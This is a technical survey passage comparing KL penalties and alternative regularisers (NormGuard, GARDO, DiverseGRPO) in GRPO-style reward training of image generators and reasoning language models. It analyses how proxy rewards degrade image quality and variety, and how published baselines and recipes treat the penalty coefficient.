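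Limiting each update doesn't stop gold scores from falling, however. In the curves from *Flow-DPPO*, they rose at first for every method and then fell as training continued, although Flow-DPPO's fell less. Its final divergence on Stable Diffusion 3.5, $1.16\times10^{-3}$, was about 11,600 times the threshold for a single round. Because divergence grows with the square of the distance, about 108 rounds at the threshold, all in the same direction, would be enough to reach that divergence.

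Two experiments combine the KL penalty with a limit on each update. The FLUX.2 run with β = 0.001, described earlier, seems to have used Flow-DPPO's mask as well, so the penalty helped there in addition to the mask. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* compares Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard on text rendering, each with β = 0.04 and without the penalty. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO considerably, and when both methods used it, GRPO-Guard did better throughout.

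The supplement plots these results as curves but doesn't discuss whether adding the penalty to GRPO-Guard improved its gold score. Text rendering is also a poor test of this, because GRPO-Guard had already kept 99% of the base model's gold average on that task without a penalty. On GenEval it had lost 11%, so repeating the four runs with that reward would show more clearly whether the penalty helps GRPO-Guard.

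## Penalties that restrain only some departures from the base model

The KL term penalises helpful and harmful changes to the velocity alike. Critics object that this slows the rise in reward and keeps the model close to a generator that already got some prompts wrong. The first objection doesn't always hold, since a mild penalty raised the final score in *Flow-DPPO*. The penalised Flow-GRPO checkpoint, which kept drawing a toy for "a purple bear", is some evidence for the second.

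One response is to keep the base model as a reference and penalise only the departures that do damage. That requires some way of recognising them. NormGuard goes by the direction in which the velocity changes, GARDO by the finished image, and DiverseGRPO by the sampling step. (DDRL takes another route and adds the original denoising loss as an anchor.)

### Velocities that grow too long

Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGuard*, compared the length of the velocity vector before and after reward training. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with three methods, none of them GRPO:

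- DiffusionNFT adds noise to generated images and steers the velocity towards the good ones and away from the bad ones.
- AWM (Advantage Weighted Matching) repeats the regression from pretraining but weights each image by its advantage.
- DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) learns from pairs of a better and a worse image.

All three made the velocity 5% to 15% longer than the base model's, by a similar proportion at every step.

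The extra length reaches the picture because the sampler starts from the noise $x_1$ and subtracts the total displacement $D$ that the velocities add up to, so $x_0=x_1-D$. If every velocity were longer by a fraction $\delta$ and pointed the same way, the result would be

$$x_0'=x_1-(1+\delta)D=(1+\delta)\,x_0-\delta\,x_1$$

The starting noise is almost uncorrelated with the picture, so a velocity that is too long by a small fraction $\delta$ raises the latent's average squared size, or energy, by roughly $2\delta$. A velocity 10% too long gives about 20% too much energy, which Pan and colleagues link to harsh contrast, over-sharpened edges and odd white balance. They also found that training raised the variance of brightness within each decoded image by 24% in one setting and 46% in another. The 46% increase is larger than the calculation predicts, since a 15% longer velocity gives only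 about a third more energy, but the calculation applies to the latent, not the decoded image.

### Why shrinking the velocity afterwards doesn't help

Classifier-free guidance also lengthens the velocity, and shrinking the velocity at each sampling step while keeping its direction is a simple fix that works there. Pan and colleagues applied it to reward-trained models, shrinking each velocity to the base model's length. PickScore changed by at most 0.004 in four set-ups, and the images still looked over-sharpened and badly lit.

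They explain that guidance adds the extra length at sampling time, so rescaling undoes it, whereas reward training builds the length into the weights and the rest of the network adapts to it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and their only evidence on image quality after rescaling is example pictures.

They also argue that the extra length does not consistently raise the reward, so penalizing it should not lower the reward. To check, they calculated how much the reward would change if the velocity at time $t$ were slightly longer. This is $v_\theta\cdot a(t)$, where $a(t)$ is the gradient of the final reward with respect to the half-finished image. Across 6,400 images, its sign varied and its spread was between 3 and 100 times its average.

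That evidence is weaker than it looks. With 6,400 independent images, the standard error of the average is one eightieth of the spread, so at a step where the spread is three times the average, the average is about 27 standard errors from zero. The effect is small for any one image but consistent across images, and training averages over many of them. One result of the rescaling test also suggests that length matters. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 with HPSv2 raised the score from 0.289 to 0.308, and rescaling lowered it to 0.300, undoing about two fifths of the gain. Either the extra length contributed to the score, or rescaling disturbed something else that did.

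### A penalty on excess length only

NormGuard adds this to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\|v_\theta\|^2-\|v_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{\|v_{\text{ref}}\|^2}\right\}$$

NormGuard's penalty is zero when the norm of the velocity is at most that of the base model's velocity. If $u = v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}$ is the change in velocity, the KL term penalises $\|u\|^2$, while the numerator above equals $\|u\|^2+2\,u\cdot v_{\text{ref}}$. Compared with the KL term, NormGuard therefore penalises changes that point along the base velocity more and changes that point against it less.

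If the base velocity has length 10 and training changes it by 1, the KL term is the same whichever way the change points. With $\lambda=1$, NormGuard's penalty is 0.21 if the change points the same way as the base velocity, 0.01 if it is at right angles, and zero if it shortens the velocity. NormGuard requires the same extra forward pass as the KL term because it also uses the base model's prediction.

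Pan and colleagues tested NormGuard on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the four-billion-parameter FLUX.2, in seven of the twelve combinations of model, method and reward. Two language models that accept images, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4.1, compared pairs of images made with and without NormGuard. RealScore comes from a detector of AI-generated images, and a higher score means the image looks more like a photograph.

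| Model, method, reward | Reward without → with NormGuard | Qwen3.5 prefers NormGuard / baseline | GPT-4.1 prefers NormGuard / baseline | RealScore without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, DiffusionNFT, PickScore | 0.869 → 0.866 | 64% / 35% | 67% / 30% | 0.248 → 0.310 |
| SD 3.5, DPO, PickScore | 0.849 → 0.851 | 68% / 28% | 47% / 20% | 0.468 → 0.472 |
| SD 3.5, AWM, PickScore | 0.869 → 0.880 | 72% / 28% | 73% / 23% | 0.283 → 0.269 |
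| FLUX.2, DiffusionNFT, PickScore | 0.905 → 0.910 | 47% / 38% | 51% / 46% | 0.239 → 0.274 |
| FLUX.2, AWM, PickScore | 0.886 → 0.886 | 59% / 41% | 55% / 38% | 0.277 → 0.320 |
| SD 3.5, DiffusionNFT, HPSv2 | 0.308 → 0.309 | 58% / 42% | 52% / 47% | 0.218 → 0.299 |
| FLUX.2, DiffusionNFT, HPSv2 | 0.315 → 0.311 | 63% / 36% | 60% / 36% | 0.240 → 0.274 |

The reward barely changes in any row. Both automatic judges prefer NormGuard in every row, though GPT-4.1's 51 to 46 and 52 to 47 results could be due to chance. The judges were asked which image looks more like a genuine photograph, which is the wrong criterion for the test prompts that call for paintings or computer art.

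The table omits Flow-GRPO because Pan and colleagues analyse only methods that train the velocity directly, whereas GRPO's gradient passes through the probability ratio. None of these papers measures whether GRPO lengthens the velocity, but the oversaturated images from unregularised training in *UniGRPO* make it reasonable to suspect that it does.

### Early stopping, and a small KL sweep

Pan and colleagues claim that early stopping doesn't explain NormGuard's gains. They tested this on FLUX.2 with DiffusionNFT and PickScore, using baseline checkpoints from iterations 160, 180 and 200. Over those iterations, the baseline's reward rose from 0.898 to 0.905, while its RealScore fell from 0.259 to 0.240. NormGuard at iteration 200 had a reward of 0.910 and a RealScore of 0.274. An earlier baseline checkpoint might match its realism but would have a lower reward, so the claim holds for this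 setting. The claim is less certain for Stable Diffusion 3.5 with DiffusionNFT, where NormGuard ended with slightly less reward than the baseline, so a slightly earlier baseline checkpoint would be a fairer comparison.

In the same FLUX.2 setting they also varied the KL weight.

| KL weight β | PickScore, KL only | RealScore, KL only | PickScore, KL and NormGuard | RealScore, KL and NormGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
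| 0.001 | 0.903 | 0.256 | 0.899 | 0.329 |
| 0.0001 | 0.900 | 0.270 | 0.911 | 0.278 |
| 0 | 0.898 | 0.259 | 0.910 | 0.274 |

NormGuard alone beats either KL penalty alone on both scores. This comes close to a proper comparison with a tuned KL term, but it covers only two values of β, and the results look noisy. The weaker penalty gave less reward and more realism than the stronger one, the reverse of what one would expect. The figures for the run with neither penalty match the baseline's at iteration 160, not iteration 200, so that row may compare runs of different lengths. Using both penalties gave the highest RealScore but reduced reward somewhat, so NormGuard may work better as an addition to the KL term than as a replacement.

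### Penalising images whose reward looks suspicious

*GARDO* keeps the ordinary KL formula but applies it to only a few images. It argues that, in the idealised optimum, the proxy reward does harm only where it ranks a worse image above a better one, so restraining the model on correctly ranked images only slows its training.

To find the suspicious images, GARDO scores each one with the proxy and with two other predictors, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. It computes the share of the batch that the image beats on each scorer, then subtracts the average of the other two shares from the proxy's share. An image that beats 90% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% on the aesthetic score and 20% on ImageReward gets a value of 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. The paper calls this value uncertainty, although it measures how much higher the image ranks on the proxy than on the other two scorers. GARDO applies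 the KL term only to the images with the highest values, starting with the top 10%, and adjusts that share during training.

Late in GenEval training almost every image passes, so the passing images all tie on the proxy, ahead of only the few that fail. The ranking among them then depends entirely on the aesthetic score and ImageReward, and GARDO in effect penalises the correct images that score worst on these two. Neither score is therefore an independent check on GARDO, although the paper lists both as unseen.

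GARDO also resets the penalty's reference model to a copy of the current model whenever the divergence passes a threshold, and at least every 100 gradient steps. A run of 2,000 steps has about twenty resets, so the penalty soon stops measuring distance from the original base model. After that, it limits how fast the model drifts, as clipping does, but not how far it drifts from the base model.

GARDO also encourages variety by multiplying each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured in DINOv3 features. A good image that nearly duplicates another therefore gets almost no credit. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged, so the model is not rewarded for bad images just because they are unusual.

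### GARDO against a uniform penalty and against none

All the runs in this table train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, for 2,000 steps on GenEval and 600 on text rendering. HPSv3, a newer version of the Human Preference Score, is not used in training. Diversity is the average distance in DINOv3 feature space between images generated from the same prompt.

| Run | GenEval reward | HPSv3 | Diversity | Text reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
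|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| No penalty, rewards not divided by their standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Uniform KL term, β = 0.01, same change | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without the variety weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
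| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO matches the KL-free runs on reward and scores much higher on HPSv3. The uniform penalty has the best HPSv3 score on both tasks but the lowest reward. The paper attributes the lower reward to uniform regularisation, but the runs stop after equal numbers of steps, not at equal reward, so the table doesn't tell us how the uniform run would have done at a reward of 0.95.

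The uniform baseline is also stricter than its β = 0.01 suggests, because it applies the penalty to raw rewards without dividing them by their standard deviation. Flow-GRPO does divide them, so its β = 0.04 was equivalent to about 0.012 on the raw reward scale in the giraffe example, and that equivalent value shrinks as the images in a group score more alike. The uniform penalty stays at 0.01. None of these runs uses Flow-GRPO's published recipe, which combines β = 0.04 with the division.

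That recipe did reach 0.95 on GenEval in Flow-GRPO's own experiments, with the same base model and DrawBench prompts. The two methods can be roughly compared by how much each paper's scores changed from its own base-model scores. Penalised Flow-GRPO gained 0.16 on ImageReward and 0.03 on PickScore and lost 0.14 on the aesthetic score. GARDO gained 0.12 on ImageReward and 0.02 on the aesthetic score and lost 0.06 on PickScore. At equal reward the two look similar, so GARDO's advantage over a well-chosen uniform penalty may be mostly speed.

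*GARDO* comes nearer to the decisive comparison with DiffusionNFT, because there one penalised run continues for three times as long.

| DiffusionNFT run | Steps | GenEval reward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 21.85 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| Uniform KL term, β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 22.54 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| Uniform KL term, β = 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 21.96 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
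| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 22.59 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

The long penalised run trained for three times as many steps as GARDO but ended with less reward and lower scores. Its gold scores also fell as its reward rose, so some of the quality a uniform penalty seems to protect at 400 steps was there only because training hadn't got far. This is decent evidence for GARDO, but it covers only one value of β and one algorithm.

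To test the second objection, that a uniform penalty holds back useful change, the researchers trained on prompts asking for one to nine objects and tested on prompts asking for ten or eleven, which the base model almost never gets right.

| Run | Trained counts | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Uniform KL term, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
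| Uniform KL term, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The stronger penalty suppressed the new skill. The weaker one did as well as training without a penalty on ten and eleven objects, though it was far behind on the counts used in training. A mild uniform penalty seems to slow the learning of familiar tasks more than it blocks new ones.

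### How much variety training loses

The same experiments measured the collapse in diversity that Flow-GRPO had shown only in pictures. Without a penalty, GRPO training cut the DINOv3 diversity score by 29% on GenEval and 17% on text rendering, and DiffusionNFT cut it by 46%. The uniform KL term preserved almost all the diversity under GRPO, but with rewards of only 0.81 and 0.86. Zhang and Liu found that the penalised Flow-GRPO checkpoint, which scored about 0.95 on GenEval, had lost a third of its diversity on a similar measure. Some of the loss probably comes with optimising the reward, whatever the penalty.

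*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) also includes GRPO with a KL penalty among its baselines on Stable Diffusion 3.5. It measures recall, roughly the share of the base model's variety that the trained model still covers, so a model that had lost nothing would score 1. The penalised baseline's recall was 0.12 in one setting and 0.04 in another. A KL penalty evidently does not guarantee variety, although a stronger one might have kept more. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* introduced DivGenBench, a benchmark for this kind of loss of variety.

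GARDO's diversity score of 24.95 on GenEval is higher than the base model's, but training rewarded distance in DINOv3 features, the same features used to compute the score. The run without the variety weighting gives a cleaner result, and its diversity score fell about 9%.

### A bonus for rare kinds of picture

DiverseGRPO addresses variety more directly. It attributes the loss of variety to rewards that score images one at a time and to a KL term that is weakest in the early steps, and it proposes a remedy for each.

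To compute the reward, the method compares all images from one prompt using DreamSim, a network that imitates human judgements of similarity, and groups similar images into clusters. An image in a cluster of $n_k$ out of $N$ images gets a bonus of $\sqrt{N/n_k}$, which the method multiplies by 0.7 and adds to the quality score. If 20 of 24 images show an elephant from the front and 4 show it from the side, the weighted bonus is 0.77 for each front view and 1.71 for each side view. This difference gives the side views a moderate advantage if the quality score, PickScore, is about 23, as in Flow-GRPO, but it exceeds the quality score itself if PickScore is about 0.88, as in DiverseGRPO's results.

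DiverseGRPO replaces the KL term with half the squared distance between the means of the trained and base models' sampling steps, without dividing by the noise variance. It applies this penalty only to the first four steps, out of ten for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and six for FLUX.1.

*DiverseGRPO* reports more variety at matched quality. Compared with the baseline, the average DreamSim distance between images rose from 0.128 to 0.152 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore, from 0.138 to 0.158 on FLUX.1, and from 0.163 to 0.185 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on HPSv3. PickScore stayed within 0.3% of the baseline in every case, though all the quality scores are automatic. The bonus also depends on DreamSim, but separate measures of distance from the base model's images improved too. Variety still falls during training, but more slowly. The results include no DreamSim figure for the base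 model, so they don't show how much of its variety survives.

The baseline labelled Flow-GRPO has no KL term, so the matched quality makes this a sound comparison with KL-free training. The paper omits the term on the grounds that it slows quality gains too much for a comparison of trade-off curves to be feasible. That seems too strong, since with enough training Flow-GRPO's penalised PickScore run nearly matched the KL-free one. Without a KL baseline, the paper's main criticism of the KL term remains untested. A tuned KL run trained to the same PickScore would show whether the ordinary term protects variety as poorly as the paper argues. Another run, with the KL term on only the first four steps, would show whether the gain comes from the new distance or from leaving the late steps unpenalised.

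## What published recipes and code do with the term

A paper can include the KL term in its objective even if its training runs omit it, so finding out whether the penalty was used means checking the settings as well as the equations. *Flow-DPPO* includes the term, but the settings for its main runs give no β. *GRPO-Guard* takes its data and LoRA set-up from Flow-GRPO, and reports in one short sentence of its supplement that its runs use no KL loss.

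*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) groups neighbouring sampling steps into chunks and computes one probability ratio per chunk, so that a single misleading step matters less. Its objective subtracts the usual KL term, weighted by an unspecified β. The argument for chunks doesn't depend on this term, and the derivation omits it because it is the same with or without chunks. Savani and colleagues also write the term into their objective and give the usual reason, that it preserves the base model's general abilities. In both papers, the formula alone is consistent with either β = 0.04 or β = 0.

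The table lists nine methods whose treatment of the term is clearer. The last column shows what each paper measured besides the trained reward.

| Method | Base model | Trained reward | KL term | β | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GenEval, text or PickScore | On every image | 0.04; 0.01 for PickScore | Five quality and preference scores |
| dFlowGRPO | FUDOKI | GenEval | Runs with and without it | 0.01 and 0 | DrawBench scores |
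| GARDO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GenEval or text | Only on suspicious images | 0.01 or 0.04 in its uniform baselines | HPSv3, diversity |
| Flow-DPPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1, FLUX.2 | GenEval2 | In the objective | Not stated for the main runs; 0.001 in one test | PickScore, HPSv2 |
| DiverseGRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 | PickScore or HPSv3, plus a variety bonus | Squared distance on the first four steps instead | 0 in the baseline | DreamSim diversity |
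| JKO-GRPO | Robot-control model | Task success | Penalty on how far actions move instead | 0 | Success on new scenes |
| *GRPO-Guard* | Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 | GenEval, text or PickScore | None | 0 | Three preference scores, human ratings |
| DanceGRPO | FLUX, Stable Diffusion 1.4, HunyuanVideo | HPS and CLIP score; VideoAlign for video | None | 0 | GenEval, PickScore, human ratings |
| Plain GRPO in *Learning What to Trust* | FLUX | HPS | None | 0 | PickScore, ImageReward |

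Of the nine papers in the table, only Flow-GRPO relies on the ordinary KL penalty, applied to every image, for its main results. Most of the others look for a better restraint or do without one. The table is weak evidence of how common the penalty is, because Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO in their survey, and several of the nine were included because they study reward hacking.

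### The advice in Flow-GRPO's code

In the README for the Flow-GRPO code, whose latest changelog entry is from November 2025, Liu and colleagues describe four steps for adding a new generator:

1. Adapt the sampling and training scripts to the model.
2. Set the sampler's noise to zero and check that the images look normal.
3. Collect and train on a single batch per round, and check that every probability ratio is exactly 1.
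4. Start with β = 0 and watch whether the reward rises, adjusting the noise level if necessary.

They add that most other settings carry over from one model to another.

Step 4 is sensible debugging advice. If the reward stays flat with the penalty on, the cause could be a bug or too large a β, and turning the penalty off rules out the large β. But the list gives no advice on choosing β afterwards, and the README's section on important hyperparameters, which covers group sizes and the number of updates, doesn't mention β either. Someone who follows the steps will end up training without the penalty, and they can't tell from a rising reward whether training has caused damage. In Flow-GRPO's GenEval experiments, the reward reached 0.95 with or without the penalty.

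The README also recommends three changes that speed up training: train on only some of the sampling steps, use the sampler from *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling*, and turn off classifier-free guidance. The last of these could make the KL term harder to use. Guidance runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

$$v_{\text{guided}}=v_{\text{empty}}+s\,(v_{\text{prompt}}-v_{\text{empty}})$$

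Liu and colleagues write that training without guidance teaches the network to produce the guided result in a single pass. To do that exactly, the network has to change its prediction by $(s-1)(v_{\text{prompt}}-v_{\text{empty}})$, where $s$ is the guidance strength. At $s=4$, the change is three times the difference between the base model's predictions with and without the prompt.

If the code also computes the base model's velocity without guidance, the KL term penalises this change and pulls the trained model towards unguided images, which usually look worse than the base model's guided ones. Using the guided velocity as the reference would avoid the conflict but take an extra network pass. The conflict may be mild. *dFlowGRPO* trained without guidance and still got better scores with a β of 0.01, though on a model that works with discrete tokens.

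### What is left when β is zero

The same README recommends 48 groups of 24 images per round, which training splits into two updates. Clipping has no effect on the first update, and by the earlier arithmetic, hardly any good images would reach the upper clipping limit in the second. With this recipe and β = 0, the learning rate and the length of the run are therefore the main limits on how far the model moves.

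Savani and colleagues discuss the extreme case of one update per round, where clipping has no effect and GRPO reduces to an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty. They describe this as a simpler variant for cases where generating samples takes little compute, since it has no clipping range to tune and the KL term still stabilises training. DanceGRPO instead keeps the clipping and drops the penalty. With one or two updates per round, clipping looks easier to give up than the penalty.

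Step 3 of the README's checklist sets up this one-update case as a test. If someone kept those settings for step 4, the loss would contain no working restraint.

### How training libraries expose the setting

VeRL-Omni is an open-source library for training generators on rewards. Its main Flow-GRPO example trains Qwen-Image to render text, using a vision-language model as the judge. VeRL-Omni's *FlowGRPO Trainer* (2026) lists the KL term under optional tuning, with a switch to turn it on and a coefficient of 0.001. The settings the page lists for the example script don't include the switch. The library's page on Liu and colleagues' method describes a KL penalty as available but dependent on the training configuration.

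The coefficient, 0.001, is a fortieth of the 0.04 that Flow-GRPO used for text rendering, though β values aren't directly comparable between set-ups. Flow-DPPO also used 0.001 for its test on FLUX.2, and it was the larger of the two weights in NormGuard's sweep.

The documentation includes other settings that restrain training, including a cap on the size of any advantage, which would reduce the effect of rare failures. In the earlier example, one failed image in a group of 24 had an advantage of −4.8, and a cap of 2 would cut its weight in the update by more than half. Unlike the KL term, a cap doesn't pull the model back after it has drifted.

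VeRL-Omni publishes validation curves for the text reward used in training, so users can check whether their own run learns as fast. These curves can't show whether image quality fell during training.

Another VeRL-Omni example shows what could go wrong without a KL penalty. It rewards images that are hard to compress as JPEG files, without using the prompt. The instructions remove the text-reward settings and leave the rest of the training configuration unchanged. The example is a convenient test of the code because it needs no reward model. But random noise is about the hardest thing to compress, so the generator could raise its reward by filling its images with noise. A KL term would at least penalise that.

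Flow-Factory, another training library, seems to turn the penalty off in at least one Flow-GRPO recipe. GitHub user KZF-kzf reports in *Questions about FLUX.2-klein-base-4B+FlowGRPO* that the original configuration for the four-billion-parameter FLUX.2 sets the KL weight to 0. The user raised it to 0.001 for one run that trained on HPSv2 and PickScore together, and asked whether the unstable training curves were normal. The post describes no run without the penalty, so the instability may have had another cause, such as the two rewards or the noise level.

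### Why people leave it out

Researchers mostly give practical reasons for training without the penalty. *DiverseGRPO* objects that the penalty slows quality gains, while Xue and colleagues saw little difference without it in DanceGRPO. The extra computation is a weaker reason in recent recipes. By the rough count used earlier, with ten sampling steps, the penalty adds about an eighth to the computation when two steps are trained and a fifth when six are.

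Memory matters mainly for people who train every parameter, since LoRA runs need no second copy of the network. VeRL-Omni's *Quickstart* (2026) lists computing the base model's probabilities as one of five stages at which training can run out of memory. It suggests smaller batches for that stage, which save memory but are somewhat slower.

The penalty also adds a setting to tune, β. The README's advice implies that β and the noise level are the settings most likely to need adjusting for a new model, and *The Image as Its Own Reward* reports that β was hard to get right. Finding a good value may take several full training runs, which probably use far more compute than the extra network passes.

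Some papers follow earlier ones in omitting the KL penalty. *Learning What to Trust* justifies the omission by citing DanceGRPO, which justifies it in two sentences without numbers. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a GRPO loss with clipping and no KL term, and its background section on Flow-GRPO covers the sampler, the policy and the reward but not the penalty. Someone who implemented the method from that section would leave the penalty out without having decided to. Additional papers that omit it for such reasons therefore add little evidence that omitting it produces better images.

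### Baselines that share Flow-GRPO's name

Leaving the term out also affects comparisons between methods. GRPO-Guard, DiverseGRPO and JKO-GRPO all use a "Flow-GRPO" with no KL penalty as a baseline, although the published Flow-GRPO has one. The effect depends on what the researchers measure.

A KL-free baseline can be too easy to beat on image quality. If a new method trained on GenEval reached a DeQA of 3.5, it would look like a large improvement over Flow-GRPO's KL-free run (2.77) but would be clearly worse than the penalised run (4.01). On reward, the KL-free baseline can be harder to beat, since the penalty often slows the rise in reward. With PickScore as the reward, the quality scores hardly depend on the penalty, so the two baselines lead to similar comparisons except on variety.

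Luo and colleagues trained FLUX.1 with HPSv3 as the reward and used ImageReward as a check. Their results show how much the main reported number can depend on the choice of baseline.

| Method | HPSv3 | Gain in HPSv3 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, before training | 13.80 | – | 1.086 |
| Flow-GRPO | 14.90 | 1.10 | 1.135 |
| DanceGRPO | 15.08 | 1.28 | 1.141 |
| Chunk method | 15.24 | 1.43 | 1.147 |
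| Chunk method, favouring early steps | 15.37 | 1.57 | 1.149 |

The abstract claims relative gains of up to 43% over GRPO. This matches the HPSv3 results, where the best chunk result's gain was 43% larger than Flow-GRPO's and 23% larger than DanceGRPO's. If the Flow-GRPO baseline had a KL penalty, some of the 43% may come from the penalty slowing it down. If it had none, the baseline differed from the published Flow-GRPO method.

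ImageReward rises for every method in the table, but this doesn't rule out damage from training. To reduce reward hacking, Luo and colleagues generate all their evaluation images with hybrid inference, a technique from the earlier method MixGRPO. The trained model handles the early sampling steps and the base model finishes the image. Using the base model for the final steps, where the KL term would have had its strongest effect, may hide damage to fine detail.

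Their human comparison also gives limited support to the chunk variants. Reviewers chose the best of three images for each of 40 prompts and picked one of the two chunk variants 72.5% of the time, compared with the 67% expected from choosing at random.

Models labeled "Flow-GRPO" can also reach very different rewards. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, DenseGRPO, which scores individual sampling steps, reports a GenEval score of 0.71 for its Flow-GRPO baseline, against 0.95 in the original paper. Training length may explain part of the gap, since the original run had reached only 0.72 after 400 GPU-hours. A model at 0.71 has probably drifted much less from the pretrained model than one at 0.95, so a KL penalty would matter less in DenseGRPO's comparison.

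Researchers can avoid most of these problems by running the baseline with and without the penalty and reporting β and the number of training steps for each.

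## Language-model reasoning training with and without a KL penalty

DeepSeek developed GRPO to train language models on mathematics, and researchers in that field had to decide whether to keep the KL penalty before anyone tried the method on images. They started with the penalty, weakened it, and in many cases dropped it. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so for language models the KL term compares the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give to each token.

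### From 0.04 to zero

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and used it to train a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. It set the KL coefficient β to 0.04, the value Flow-GRPO later used for GenEval and text rendering. In PPO, researchers had subtracted the KL penalty from the reward at every token to keep the model from over-optimising a learned reward model. GRPO moves the penalty into the loss, which makes the advantages simpler to compute. *DeepSeekMath* also used a learned reward model, and it made a single update per round. Clipping has no effect on the first update of a round, so the KL term was the only part of the loss that limited how far the model moved. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

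A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used a much weaker penalty. Its first model, R1-Zero, learned from rule-based rewards for its final answers and format. The penalty coefficient was 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 updates. The penalty therefore limited how far R1-Zero could move between replacements, but not how far it moved in total. Over 10,400 updates, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

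*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty. It argues that the restriction "is not necessary" because a model that learns long chains of reasoning can move far from where it started, while training on human preferences is meant to adjust a model without moving it far. The reward is again set by a rule, 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

DAPO raised the 2024 AIME score from 30 with plain GRPO to 50. It reports results as changes are added one at a time, such as a looser clipping limit and a softer penalty for overlong answers, but removing the KL term is not one of those changes, so the 20-point gain doesn't show the effect of dropping the penalty. Later papers still cite DAPO when they leave the penalty out. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, does so, citing better exploration.

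### Whether long reasoning has to escape the penalty

We can also use the earlier arithmetic for images to check DAPO's reason for dropping the penalty. A gain of one standard deviation in reward offsets 1/β units of KL over the whole answer, or 25 at β = 0.04. An image uses a fixed number of sampling steps, but a reasoning model's answers get longer as it learns, so the same 25 units are spread over more and more tokens.

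| Recipe | β | KL units offset by one standard deviation | Length limit (tokens) | Units per token at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 0.04 | 25 | 1,024 | 0.024 |
| R1-Zero, early training | 0.001 | 1,000 | 32,768 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeekMath's β at DAPO's length | 0.04 | 25 | 20,480 | 0.0012 |

Between the two DeepSeek papers, the coefficient fell 40-fold and the length limit rose 32-fold, so the KL divergence allowed per token hardly changed. Keeping β = 0.04 at DAPO's length limit would have cut that amount to a twentieth. GRPO runs on a seven-billion-parameter model in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) ended with a divergence of 0.06. If that is an average per token, the same drift over a 20,480-token answer would total about 1,230, and the penalty at β = 0.04 would be 49 standard deviations of reward.

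DAPO's reason for dropping the KL penalty is a good argument against a penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 and a fixed reference. It is much weaker against R1-Zero's recipe, because R1-Zero moved very far from its initial model even with a penalty.

### Runs that kept the penalty or varied it

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, argues that DAPO's reason for removing the KL penalty holds for raw pretrained models, which have to learn a new way of writing, but not for every model. NVIDIA's researchers started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason in coherent steps, and found that a small penalty (β = 0.0001) helped keep training stable and the model's choices varied. As training went on, the penalty came to dominate the loss, so they periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the model.

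The trained model improved on its starting point by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Those gains came from the whole recipe, including looser clipping and more varied data, so the penalty's contribution is unclear. The effect of the resets is also hard to isolate, because each one restarted the optimiser and some coincided with new data or other settings. Even with the penalty, validation scores fell towards the end of the first run, and in the third the model began repeating its answers without stopping, which the researchers fixed by penalising unfinished responses.

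Papers that tried several coefficients disagree:

- *iGRPO* (2026), a variant in which the model refines its own earlier answers, compared several values of β including 0. The penalty brought only marginal gains, so the paper recommends leaving it out for simplicity.
- *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025), on training models to use software tools, included the KL coefficient in a grid search and settled on 0.001 for both of its model sizes.
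- *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move through a scene until it reached a given viewpoint. It succeeded 24.8% of the time before GRPO, 15.0% after training with β = 0.05, and 9.4% with β = 0.01.

The last result gives the most reason to worry about dropping the penalty, because loosening it made the results worse. Even with the stricter setting, the model ended well below its starting point, so a penalty can slow the damage from a badly matched reward and still not make the training worthwhile.

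Some of these comparisons change the learning rate along with the KL penalty. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) trained models with β at 0 and at 0.04, but its Llama model used a learning rate five times lower with the penalty than without it, because higher rates made training unstable. A difference between the two Llama runs could therefore come from either the penalty or the learning rate.

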